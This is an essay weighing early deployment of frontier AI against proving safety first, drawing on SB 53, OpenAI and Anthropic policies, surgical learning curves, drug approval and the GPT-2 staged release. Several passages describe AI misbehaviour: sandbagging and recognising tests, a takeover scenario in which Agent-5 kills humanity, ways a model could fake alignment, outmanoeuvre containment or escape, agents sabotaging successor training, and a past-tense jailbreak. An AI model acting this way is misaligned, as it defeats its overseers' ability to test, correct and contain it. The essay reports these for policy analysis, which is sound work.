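# Does building experience justify deploying powerful AI systems early?

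## What the argument for early deployment claims

Some developers argue that they should deploy powerful AI systems early. Testing before release never covers everything users will do, and these developers believe that real use reveals safety problems that tests miss. They also argue that a careful company that holds back leaves this experience to less careful companies. Critics think a developer should show that a system is safe before exposing people to it.

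### Frontier developers and the kinds of deployment

The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train what a California State Assembly bill analysis described as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The bill became law in September 2025 as SB 53. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each published part of the argument for early deployment.

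Deployment means putting a model to real use. It is internal when the developer's own staff use the model, limited when selected outside partners use it, and public when anyone can use it. Anthropic deployed closely related models in all three ways within four months of 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's infrastructure.

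Anthropic began a limited deployment of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic kept it from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

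Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained limited to vetted partners, but adds classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of its abilities). When a classifier detects such a request, an older, weaker model answers instead. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

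One underlying model can therefore be in public and limited deployment at the same time, with different safeguards. This makes the phrase "early deployment" ambiguous, since someone might favour giving a new model to fifty security teams but oppose giving it to everyone. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, which includes limited and public deployment but not internal deployment. Large frontier developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report in writing.

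### Two halves that can come apart

The first half of the argument is that developers learn how to make the next AI system safe by deploying the current one. OpenAI sets out this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually stronger models and applying the lessons from each to the next.

The second half of the argument is that when a developer holds back, others gain the expertise instead. Anthropic gave this reasoning in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), which sets out its approach to managing catastrophic risk. The company argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while its rivals carried on without strong ones, the least protected companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and careful companies could no longer carry out useful research on safety.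 Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, describes the same worry as less responsible actors taking the lead.

Anthropic's passage is about pausing development. A developer can delay a release without pausing development, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the public while working on the models that followed. The argument for early release therefore also has to assume that a developer who keeps training new models but releases them late falls behind. That may be true, perhaps because such a developer earns less or sees less of how people use its systems.

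The two halves of the argument also support different deployment policies. A developer that deploys to learn should deploy as widely as the learning requires, then stop to absorb the results. A developer that deploys to stay level with rivals has to match their schedule, whether or not anyone has absorbed the results. The first half would apply even if there were only one AI developer in the world, but the second depends entirely on who the other developers are and how they behave.

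### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Experience improves outcomes.
2. The gains repay the early losses, on terms fair to those who bear them.
3. Harm shows in time for someone to undo it.
4. Narrower use would not teach the same lessons.
5. Restraint would shift expertise to less careful developers.

The claim that experience improves outcomes combines two ideas, that results get better as use accumulates and that the use causes the improvement. A new model might instead behave better than the last because training methods improved for reasons unrelated to deployment. Lessons from one model must also apply to the next, and OpenAI regards insights from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

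Early losses are the extra harm that people suffer in the first cases, compared with what the established method would have caused. Whether later gains justify these losses depends partly on the size of each and partly on who is harmed and who benefits. The people harmed at the start are mostly not the people who benefit later, so the gains can exceed the losses overall while the first group still has a fair complaint, particularly if nobody told them they were among the first cases.

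The premise about timing also has two parts, that someone notices the harm and that someone can reverse it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did temporarily in 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because other people then have copies. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what users have already done with its help.

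"Narrower use" covers internal and limited deployment. OpenAI recently paused an internal model that had been working for long stretches on open-ended tasks, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that the existing pre-deployment tests missed. This is good evidence that developers can learn things from use that they do not learn from tests. It is weaker evidence, if any, for public release, because the users were the company's own staff. But the public brings a much greater variety of tasks, and attackers with a real motive, so one case is not enough to settle the question.

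The premise about restraint is a claim about what would happen if a careful developer held back. It holds only if rivals are close enough to take the lead and are less careful. It also depends on the earlier premises. If use teaches little about safety, rivals gain little safety expertise by deploying first, and if limited deployment teaches as much as public deployment, a careful developer can keep its expertise without a public release. In either case, an economic version of the premise would remain, in which sales pay for the research.

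The first half of the argument requires all of the first four premises to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. This figure is just a caution, because the premises are probably not independent, and each is true to a degree and for some kinds of harm more than others. If a premise fails, the argument may still support a narrower conclusion. For example, if narrower use does teach the same lessons, the argument still supports early limited deployment.

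### The learning curve

A learning curve is the change in results, such as errors, deaths or time taken, as the number of cases done rises. Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies*, described the usual pattern: improvement is fastest at first and then tails off until performance is steady. The common formula for it is a power law:

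y = a × n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of the case, counting from 1, and y is the result at that case, with lower values better. The constant a is the result at the first case, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The constant b sets the speed of learning. Doubling n multiplies y by 2⁻ᵇ, whatever n is, so each doubling of experience brings the same proportional improvement.

Suppose that each doubling cuts errors by 20%. Then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the chance of an error at the first case is 10%, the curve runs as follows:

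| Case | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% × 0.8 | 8% |
| 4 | 10% × 0.8² | 6.4% |
| 8 | 10% × 0.8³ | 5.12% |

The error rate halves by about the ninth case and halves again by about the 75th. The people in the earliest cases therefore bear most of the avoidable harm per case, and starting over with a new method puts a new group of people in that position.

Ramsay, Wallace and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the learning curve effect in health technologies*, searched 22 databases in medicine, psychology, engineering and other fields. They found that the power law was the most widely cited learning curve shape and proposed it as the standard for judging the others. But when the group had tried several shapes on real surgical records for the 2001 report, none did significantly better than the others. In the simple version of the power law, errors also keep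 falling towards zero, which seldom happens in practice. A variant adds a constant for the level at which improvement stops.

Surgical researchers often apply the formula to time rather than harm. *Analysis of the learning curve for neuroendoscopic evacuation of basal ganglia hemorrhage*, on an operation to remove blood from deep in the brain, used it for operating time during the first phase of learning and a straight line after that. *Learning curve analysis of applying Seprafilm hyaluronic acid/carboxymethylcellulose membrane during laparoscopic hysterectomy* likewise related the time surgeons took to place a membrane to the patient's number in the sequence. Time is easy to record, but Ramsay and colleagues warned in 2001 that a faster operation is not necessarily better and may even cause more complications. They judged that rare yes-or-no outcomes are often the best measures of performance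 and the hardest to analyse.

In AI, it is not obvious what n should count. A popular model may handle an enormous number of conversations in a day without changing. The developer learns by studying the records and changing the safeguards or the next model. If n counts these revisions, a developer with a vast number of users may still be only a few steps along the curve.

### Why surgery is a useful comparison

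Surgeons regularly take up new methods. Even skilled surgeons do worse at first, their mistakes harm patients, and hospitals record what happens to those patients. *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019), a good practice guide from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, defines the learning curve in terms of increased risk to patients while a surgeon or team gains competence. The College adds that a team may not realise it was on the steepest part until it has moved past it.

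Surgery is a closer comparison to AI than drug development is, although new drugs also carry uncertain risks. Few regulations govern the introduction of a new surgical technique, and the College concedes that surgeons have often developed techniques without the rigour usual for medicines. In surgery, as in AI, the innovators have largely decided when to begin and on whom.

Surgeons have also had a similar argument. According to Ramsay and colleagues, early enthusiasts for a new operation often resist rigorous evaluation because it would test the operation before surgeons had learned it. Once results have settled, the same enthusiasts are already convinced that it works and object that a trial would deny patients a good treatment. Health researchers call this Buxton's law: it is always too early to evaluate until, suddenly, it is too late. Surgeons' main response has been IDEAL, a framework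 for evaluating new operations in stages.

Consent is one limit of the comparison. The College expects surgeons to tell patients that a technique is new, how much experience the surgeon has with it, what the evidence is and what the alternatives are. In a survey that the College cites, about 80% of patients asked about three techniques said they could not decide without knowing whether it would be the surgeon's first time. Someone who signs up for a new AI model may receive roughly equivalent information, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with that model has not agreed to the risk.

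AI can also harm many more people at once than surgery can. An operation injures one patient at a time, although a bad technique can hurt many before anyone stops it. The College mentions a breast surgeon who harmed large numbers of women with a procedure he had devised. For AI, SB 53 sets the threshold of catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's range of harms runs from harm to one person up to irrecoverable loss for humanity. Surgical records can therefore show how early losses build up over a series of cases, but they provide very little evidence about a single case that outweighs all the others.

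AI models also change faster than operations do. In the IDEAL stages, as the College sets them out, an operation evolves during the early phases and is stable by the time surgeons compare it with the alternatives in a large trial. AI models are rarely stable for that long. Mythos Preview reached partners in April 2026, and Mythos 5 replaced it in June. Version 5.1 was out by 1 September, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the next version, which scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test where its predecessor had scored 61.7%. Replacing models this often lets a developer correct a fault for every user at once, which no surgeon can do, but much of the experience people gather is with a model that will soon go out of use.

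## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Experience with a model that will soon be replaced is still useful if the next model resembles it. OpenAI bases its case for early release on this kind of continuity. In its 2025 statement on safety, it said it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities at most kinds of work, as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

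These two views lead to opposite policies. If the jump is sudden, a developer cannot learn much from the weaker systems that come before it, and can only practise for it by handling each system more cautiously than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it initially withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress is gradual, the current system is the best available guide to the next one, and a developer learns by putting it to use. According to OpenAI, people in the field who expected a jump thought the release of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

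### Small steps

OpenAI claims three benefits for releasing models in a series. Developers learn how people use and misuse a system, which helps them design safeguards for the next one. Society has time to adapt because each improvement is small. More people also get the benefits of AI. Wider access is a benefit to weigh against the risks, but it does not reduce them. Adaptation could reduce harm even if the developer learned nothing. For example, banks might tighten their identity checks after encountering the first crude voice imitators.

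On this view, releasing models in small steps also reduces the harm from mistakes. Somebody eventually has to learn how people behave with powerful AI, and a developer that holds back its weaker models will learn it from a stronger one, when a mistake does more damage.

How much a developer can learn from releasing a system probably depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI worries about misuse by people, disruption of society, and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour conflicts with human values or instructions. Misuse and disruption depend on how millions of people respond to a system, which no laboratory can reproduce. Misalignment may be easier to notice inside the company, where staff give models long and demanding tasks, as OpenAI's staff did with the internal model that the company paused.

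OpenAI admits several limits to its argument. One is that lessons from earlier models, or from models trained with different methods, may be of limited use for new ones. This limit is serious because training methods change. When OpenAI published the statement, it was adjusting to a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and it wanted to learn from real use how to make those models safe too.

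OpenAI also accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it would probably test the model in secure settings while it worked on the risks. It might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. So OpenAI does not treat the chance to learn as enough reason to release every model. Its argument is most convincing for models whose worst failures people can tolerate and recover from.

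### What tests miss

Developers need to learn from users only if better tests couldn't teach them the same lessons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives reasons to doubt that tests could. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

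Some of the gap comes from faults in the tests. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts. Testing for a dangerous ability may mean asking the model to do something dangerous, such as part of the work of developing a weapon. In some experiments, models have done worse on tests than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. During 2025, models more commonly distinguished tests from real use. Better questions would fix the shortcuts, but they would not help much with a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

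Even a sound benchmark can miss problems that appear in practice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, found that models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

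The researchers who studied warm models found the models' errors by experiment. The usual benchmarks missed these errors, but a developer who thought to look could have found them before release. The study therefore does not support the inference Bengio and colleagues draw from it, that some harms surface only during deployment. The medical study is better evidence for learning from use because its answers came from real interactions, but it covers only one field, and a limited deployment in a few hospitals might have produced the same evidence.

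Nobody can think of every test in advance. Researchers found, for example, that they could bypass a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Even a trick this simple has to occur to someone before it can be tested. Public users try an enormous variety of wordings, and some are looking for weaknesses.

Developers can use what these people find, because training a model to resist a jailbreak (a prompt that gets it to do something its developer trained it to refuse) requires specific examples of the attack. Users supply examples, the developer trains against them, and attackers then look for new ones. This is probably the clearest way that use makes a later model safer. According to Bengio and colleagues, the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. This is roughly what we would expect if learning from use reduced the success rate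 only down to some level, although better training alone could produce the same pattern.

A developer could also collect examples of attacks before a public release by running a contest. One project that Bengio and colleagues mention collected more than 60,000 successful attacks by asking a crowd of people to try. However, a contest would attract fewer people with a real motive to do harm than a public release would.

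Developers also learn very little from use unless someone records what goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues found that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring made it hard to tell how well current safety practices work. They also warned that problems are difficult to fix after deployment because fixing them disrupts the operations that rely on the model. So although the evaluation gap is a good reason to want evidence from real use, it is a weaker reason to expect that developers will gather and act on that evidence.

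### The internal-public gap

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the independent evaluator METR questioned the assumption, made in the argument so far, that a model starts to matter when it is publicly released. Testing before release is standard for products such as cars and children's toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, but an AI model can be dangerous while its developer is still the only one using it.

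An author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later developed this worry into a case against delaying release, in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the end of June 2026. The author is concerned with two disasters. In one, a misaligned AI takes control of the world for a goal that no human has. In the other, an AI takes control on behalf of one person or a small group. A simplified version of how either could happen goes as follows:

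1. A company deploys a model internally. The model does AI research on its own and builds a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor to the public. If it has both the goal of taking control and the ability to do so, it takes control.
3. Otherwise, the company puts the successor to work on its own research, and the cycle begins again.

Although the disaster happens after a public release, the model that did the research had already determined its successor's goals. Once a company has handed all its AI research to a model with bad goals, that model is in a very strong position, and requiring a later model to pass safety tests before release will probably come too late.

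The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario. A model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is misaligned. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, but the last good chance to prevent this comes before the end of 2027. The scenario makes the argument easier to follow but is not evidence that events would go this way.

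AI Futures Notes gives four reasons why a plan never to release a model capable of taking over would probably fail. The model might fake good behaviour well enough that nobody saw a problem. It might outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, including in the political struggle over its release. It would be extremely useful, so competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release it. It might escape from the company's computers, or someone might steal it.

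Delay also has drawbacks. When the public can use only much weaker models, AI may advance faster than society can understand or respond to it, and a few people have the strongest systems to themselves. Outside researchers have worse models to study and worse tools for safety work, and everyone else lacks the help with reasoning and coordination that better models could give. The author thinks limited deployment would miss most of the benefits of release, because full public release does more to reveal what the models can do and make people aware of it. The author presents this as a guess, but if it is right, narrower use would teach less than full release.

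This argument implies that a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal deployment. A company could meet that condition by delaying its own use of a new model for as long as it delays the public's. The argument therefore supports keeping the gap between internal and public release small, and it supports early release only when the company will use the model early anyway.

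This argument also relies on other people to act. Releasing a model doesn't change the goals of the copy doing research inside the company. Release helps if outsiders notice something alarming and persuade the company or a government to respond before the research has gone too far. Unlike OpenAI's argument, which depends on the developer learning from use, this one depends mainly on the public and governments learning.

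### Misuse and faster rivals

*Beware delaying public deployment* takes several objections seriously, including that public release gives dangerous abilities to people who want to use them, for instance to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It judges the risk of a catastrophe from models at the level of Claude Mythos to be quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released that model soon after training it. With later models, developers may have to choose between releasing early and preventing this kind of misuse.

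Whether delay reduces risk depends on how far ahead one looks. Delaying the first models that pose a non-negligible risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the risk in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, the author finds the effect unclear, because public release helps people understand the risks and lets a wider range of defenders prepare. In the longer term, the worst dangers may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent. The outcome would then depend on how well society had handled AI in general, and the author thinks delay would probably have made that worse.

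The kind of weapon also matters. Attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. This is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

The author considers a different policy, in which a company always keeps its public models behind the frontier and gives its best models to defenders first. This might be the best protection against misuse in the near and medium term, but it would take discipline and cost a great deal of money. It would also be fragile, since any later jump in the public models would reach a society that had not had time to prepare. This applies OpenAI's point about small steps to public releases.

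The author thinks the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Other developers can use a released model to automate their own research, or copy some of its abilities by distillation. Either would bring powerful AI sooner and shrink the top company's lead. A developer could block requests for help with advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but these safeguards would only reduce the effect. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside.

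If rivals can learn from a released model, early release reduces the lead it is supposed to protect. This weakens the claim that careful developers must deploy early to stay ahead.

The author is also wary of laws that attach their main duties to public release. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report, with assessments of catastrophic risk, before they release a frontier model. Making companies liable for serious harm could have a similar effect, because internal use does not harm outsiders directly. The author thinks such policies may do more harm than good overall, but is far from confident. SB 53 also requires reporting on internal use, so that use would not go entirely unmonitored. Delaying public release might also lead to delays in internal use, which the author would welcome.

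### Starting the clock at public release

In late 2026, several writers proposed rules to address the worry about the gap between AI companies' internal and public models. In November, Brinton argued in *If it's not safe for the public* that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Using a METR chart of Anthropic's models, Brinton estimated that the company's gap averaged about 5 points on AECI, the chart's capability index, from late February to late September 2026. The estimate was 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic withdrew Fable.

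The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more detailed proposal on 2 December in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would count the wait from public release, so no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

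Patel expects such a rule to help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments, keep power from concentrating in the leading company, and weaken the race between companies. He wants companies to build safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks before releasing a model. He also accepts that the public version might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. Under his rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only once the public had Fable, the version with additional safeguards.

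Patel's main argument is a comparison between the risks of public release and those of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He considers self-improvement the most dangerous use of a model. He argues that if a company does not trust its monitoring to catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, it should not trust that monitoring to catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. He concludes that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

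This is right about monitoring but too strong as a general claim. Public release exposes a model to strangers who want to misuse it, while a company can largely keep such people away from its internal systems. A model might faithfully follow its developer's intentions and still be unsafe to release because a determined stranger could trick it. That model would fail a public test for a reason that has little to do with whether it would sabotage research.

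Patel also thinks the gap will grow unless someone imposes a rule. When progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in ability. Public release takes work that internal use does not, including user interfaces, agreements with cloud providers, legal checks and training for tasks such as making slides. If each release threatens more jobs, companies may fear a public or government backlash. They may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling access to current models.

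He supports this with a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these estimates are right, Anthropic already has considerable experience from using its models internally, which makes it easier to imagine a company that hardly releases anything.

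Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, replied to the essay the next day. He wrote that it had changed his mind substantially, and he agreed that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. But he was less convinced that a period of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research.

A simple calculation shows why his doubt matters. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research, and that a sound model never causes visible trouble in public. If a model of the bad kind has a 90% chance of revealing itself during the public period, a quiet period reduces the 10% to about 1%. If it has only a 20% chance of revealing itself, the figure falls to just 8%:

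(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

There are two reasons to expect the lower chance. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, as Patel allows, 90 days of public use will include almost no such research. A misaligned model might also behave well with ordinary users, who give it little opportunity to affect its successor, and badly once it has that opportunity. Public use could still reveal problems that occur in many kinds of work, such as a model deceiving users about unfinished tasks. Yedidia nonetheless thought Patel's amendment was a big improvement on Amodei's proposal, though he would much prefer to stop frontier progress altogether.

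Counting the waiting period from release would also lengthen the total wait by however long the company needs to prepare the public version. The waiting period might slow progress less than expected. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and estimates that a 60-day wait before internal use would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

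A company could also wait without releasing anything. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a minimum waiting period that begins when a developer files a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor. During that period, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, especially when many copies work together or a task runs for a long time. Testers could check directly whether the model sabotages AI research, a task that a public version might refuse, but the public would learn nothing about the model during the testing.

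## The case for showing safety before release

A waiting period gives testers time to find problems, but it doesn't specify what a developer must show when it ends. Many critics of early deployment want a stricter rule that would let developers release a model only after showing that it is safe. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so the model would stay unreleased if the evidence was unclear.

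Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI should need approval before release, as drugs do. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a company cannot simply invent a drug and put it on the market. It has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration, which takes roughly a billion dollars' worth of work, and Hinton wants at least that much for AI. He does not expect AI to stop, because he considers it too useful in science, medicine and education for people to refuse it, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of the same interview.

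The burden of proof also affects companies' incentives. A drug company earns nothing from a drug until a regulator approves it, so it has a strong motive to produce good evidence and obey the law. AI companies lack this motive, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), because rich ones simply budget for fines each year. It is reasonable to ask a developer for evidence that its model is safe, because the developer decides when to release the model, profits from it and knows more about it than anyone else.

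### The comparison with drugs

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagined a drug company, XPharma, announcing that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to handle its drug's known safety problems, and that people should start taking the drug now to get a feel for the future. The announcement parodied what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said about AI. Mizrahi thought nobody would take such a statement from a drug company seriously.

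Drug trials have several features that a public AI release lacks. Participants know they are in a trial and have agreed to it. Researchers give the new drug to a randomly chosen group and compare their results with those of the other participants, which shows whether the drug made the difference. The trials run in phases, including one after approval in which researchers check for long-term effects in a larger population. A benchmark has no comparison group, so it can show that a model answers medical questions correctly, but not whether patients who consult the model end up healthier than patients who don't.

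The parody is slightly unfair, though, because drug companies also learn by exposing people to risks they do not fully understand. But they begin with volunteers in a controlled setting. The comparison therefore counts against releasing a model to everyone at once or with known faults, but not against learning from use. Mizrahi himself wants developers to test their products on informed volunteers first, which is close to a limited deployment.

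Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined how far the comparison holds in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They conclude that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain for people to put sensible probabilities on them, and the risks may spread from one person to others.

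These difficulties do not all favour early release. The first makes approval harder to run, because a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to approve the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once or approve each combination of model and safeguards. But if harms are deeply uncertain and can reach people who never used the product, there is more reason for caution than with an ordinary drug, and the consent of volunteers covers less of the risk.

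Opponents of approval worry most about delay. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). He said new drugs and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. At that pace, if approval took a year, a company would have six newer models ready by the time it could sell the first. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up progress across the economy. The essay also warns that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot survive the process.

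Supporters of approval can reply that developers choose the two-month pace, and that approval is partly meant to slow it. They could also limit the rule to the most powerful models, which few small companies train. But people lose benefits while they wait, and a good case for approval has to include that loss.

Sacks would rather governments wait to regulate a product until it has succeeded and people understand its effects better. But by then many people may depend on the product and resist any test of it, a difficulty that Buxton's law describes for surgery.

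### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer holding back a model because of its risks. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

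Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted publicity. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could be sustained only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

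In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger versions over time so that people could study each one and discuss its effects before the next came out. It also shared the larger unreleased versions with selected partners.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Concern about malicious use of the full model |
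| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a system this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Researchers at Cornell, one of the partners, found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version released in August could change its plan.

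The findings OpenAI published in November were mixed. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, and this made the company more willing to release it. But partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had said a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

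The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters a great deal when few articles are synthetic. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles are. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds flags 95 synthetic articles and 495 human-written ones, so most of its warnings are false. At 99.9%, it flags nearly all of the synthetic articles and only about 10 human-written ones. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly to help others work on detection.

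This outcome doesn't show how much harm the staged release prevented. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the full model might have done little harm in February. Other groups had released larger language models by November, so holding GPT-2 back any longer would have protected very little. OpenAI said it kept to the plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

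Staged release also depends on security. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that progress would come in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this assumed that AGI would arrive suddenly.

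The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI's stated reason was the possible misuse of this particular model. It also thought such concerns were at an early stage and would grow, which sounds more like a gradual view than a sudden one. But in February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revision of OpenAI's original stance. Brundage's account therefore fits the nine months as a whole better than it fits the first decision.

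Either way, OpenAI was cautious and learned from use at the same time, keeping back the strongest version while the public tried weaker ones and partners studied the rest. People who want caution and people who want iteration can therefore agree on much, but they disagree about what a developer should do when the evidence is limited. Brundage feared that OpenAI's new account would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" from anyone who wanted to delay a release, and that the company would otherwise keep releasing models.

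Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, who now works at Anthropic, took a different lesson from GPT-2. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he argued that well-founded forecasts of AI risk eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify present policy. Delaying GPT-2 sacrificed little enough to be reasonable, even though the feared misuse did not appear. A similar delay to a much more useful model would need a better forecast to justify it.

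### When iteration works

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. Experience with one model is then a good guide to the next, and any new fault is likely to be small. Trager doubted that OpenAI could always meet this condition, because some of its systems might differ significantly from the ones before.

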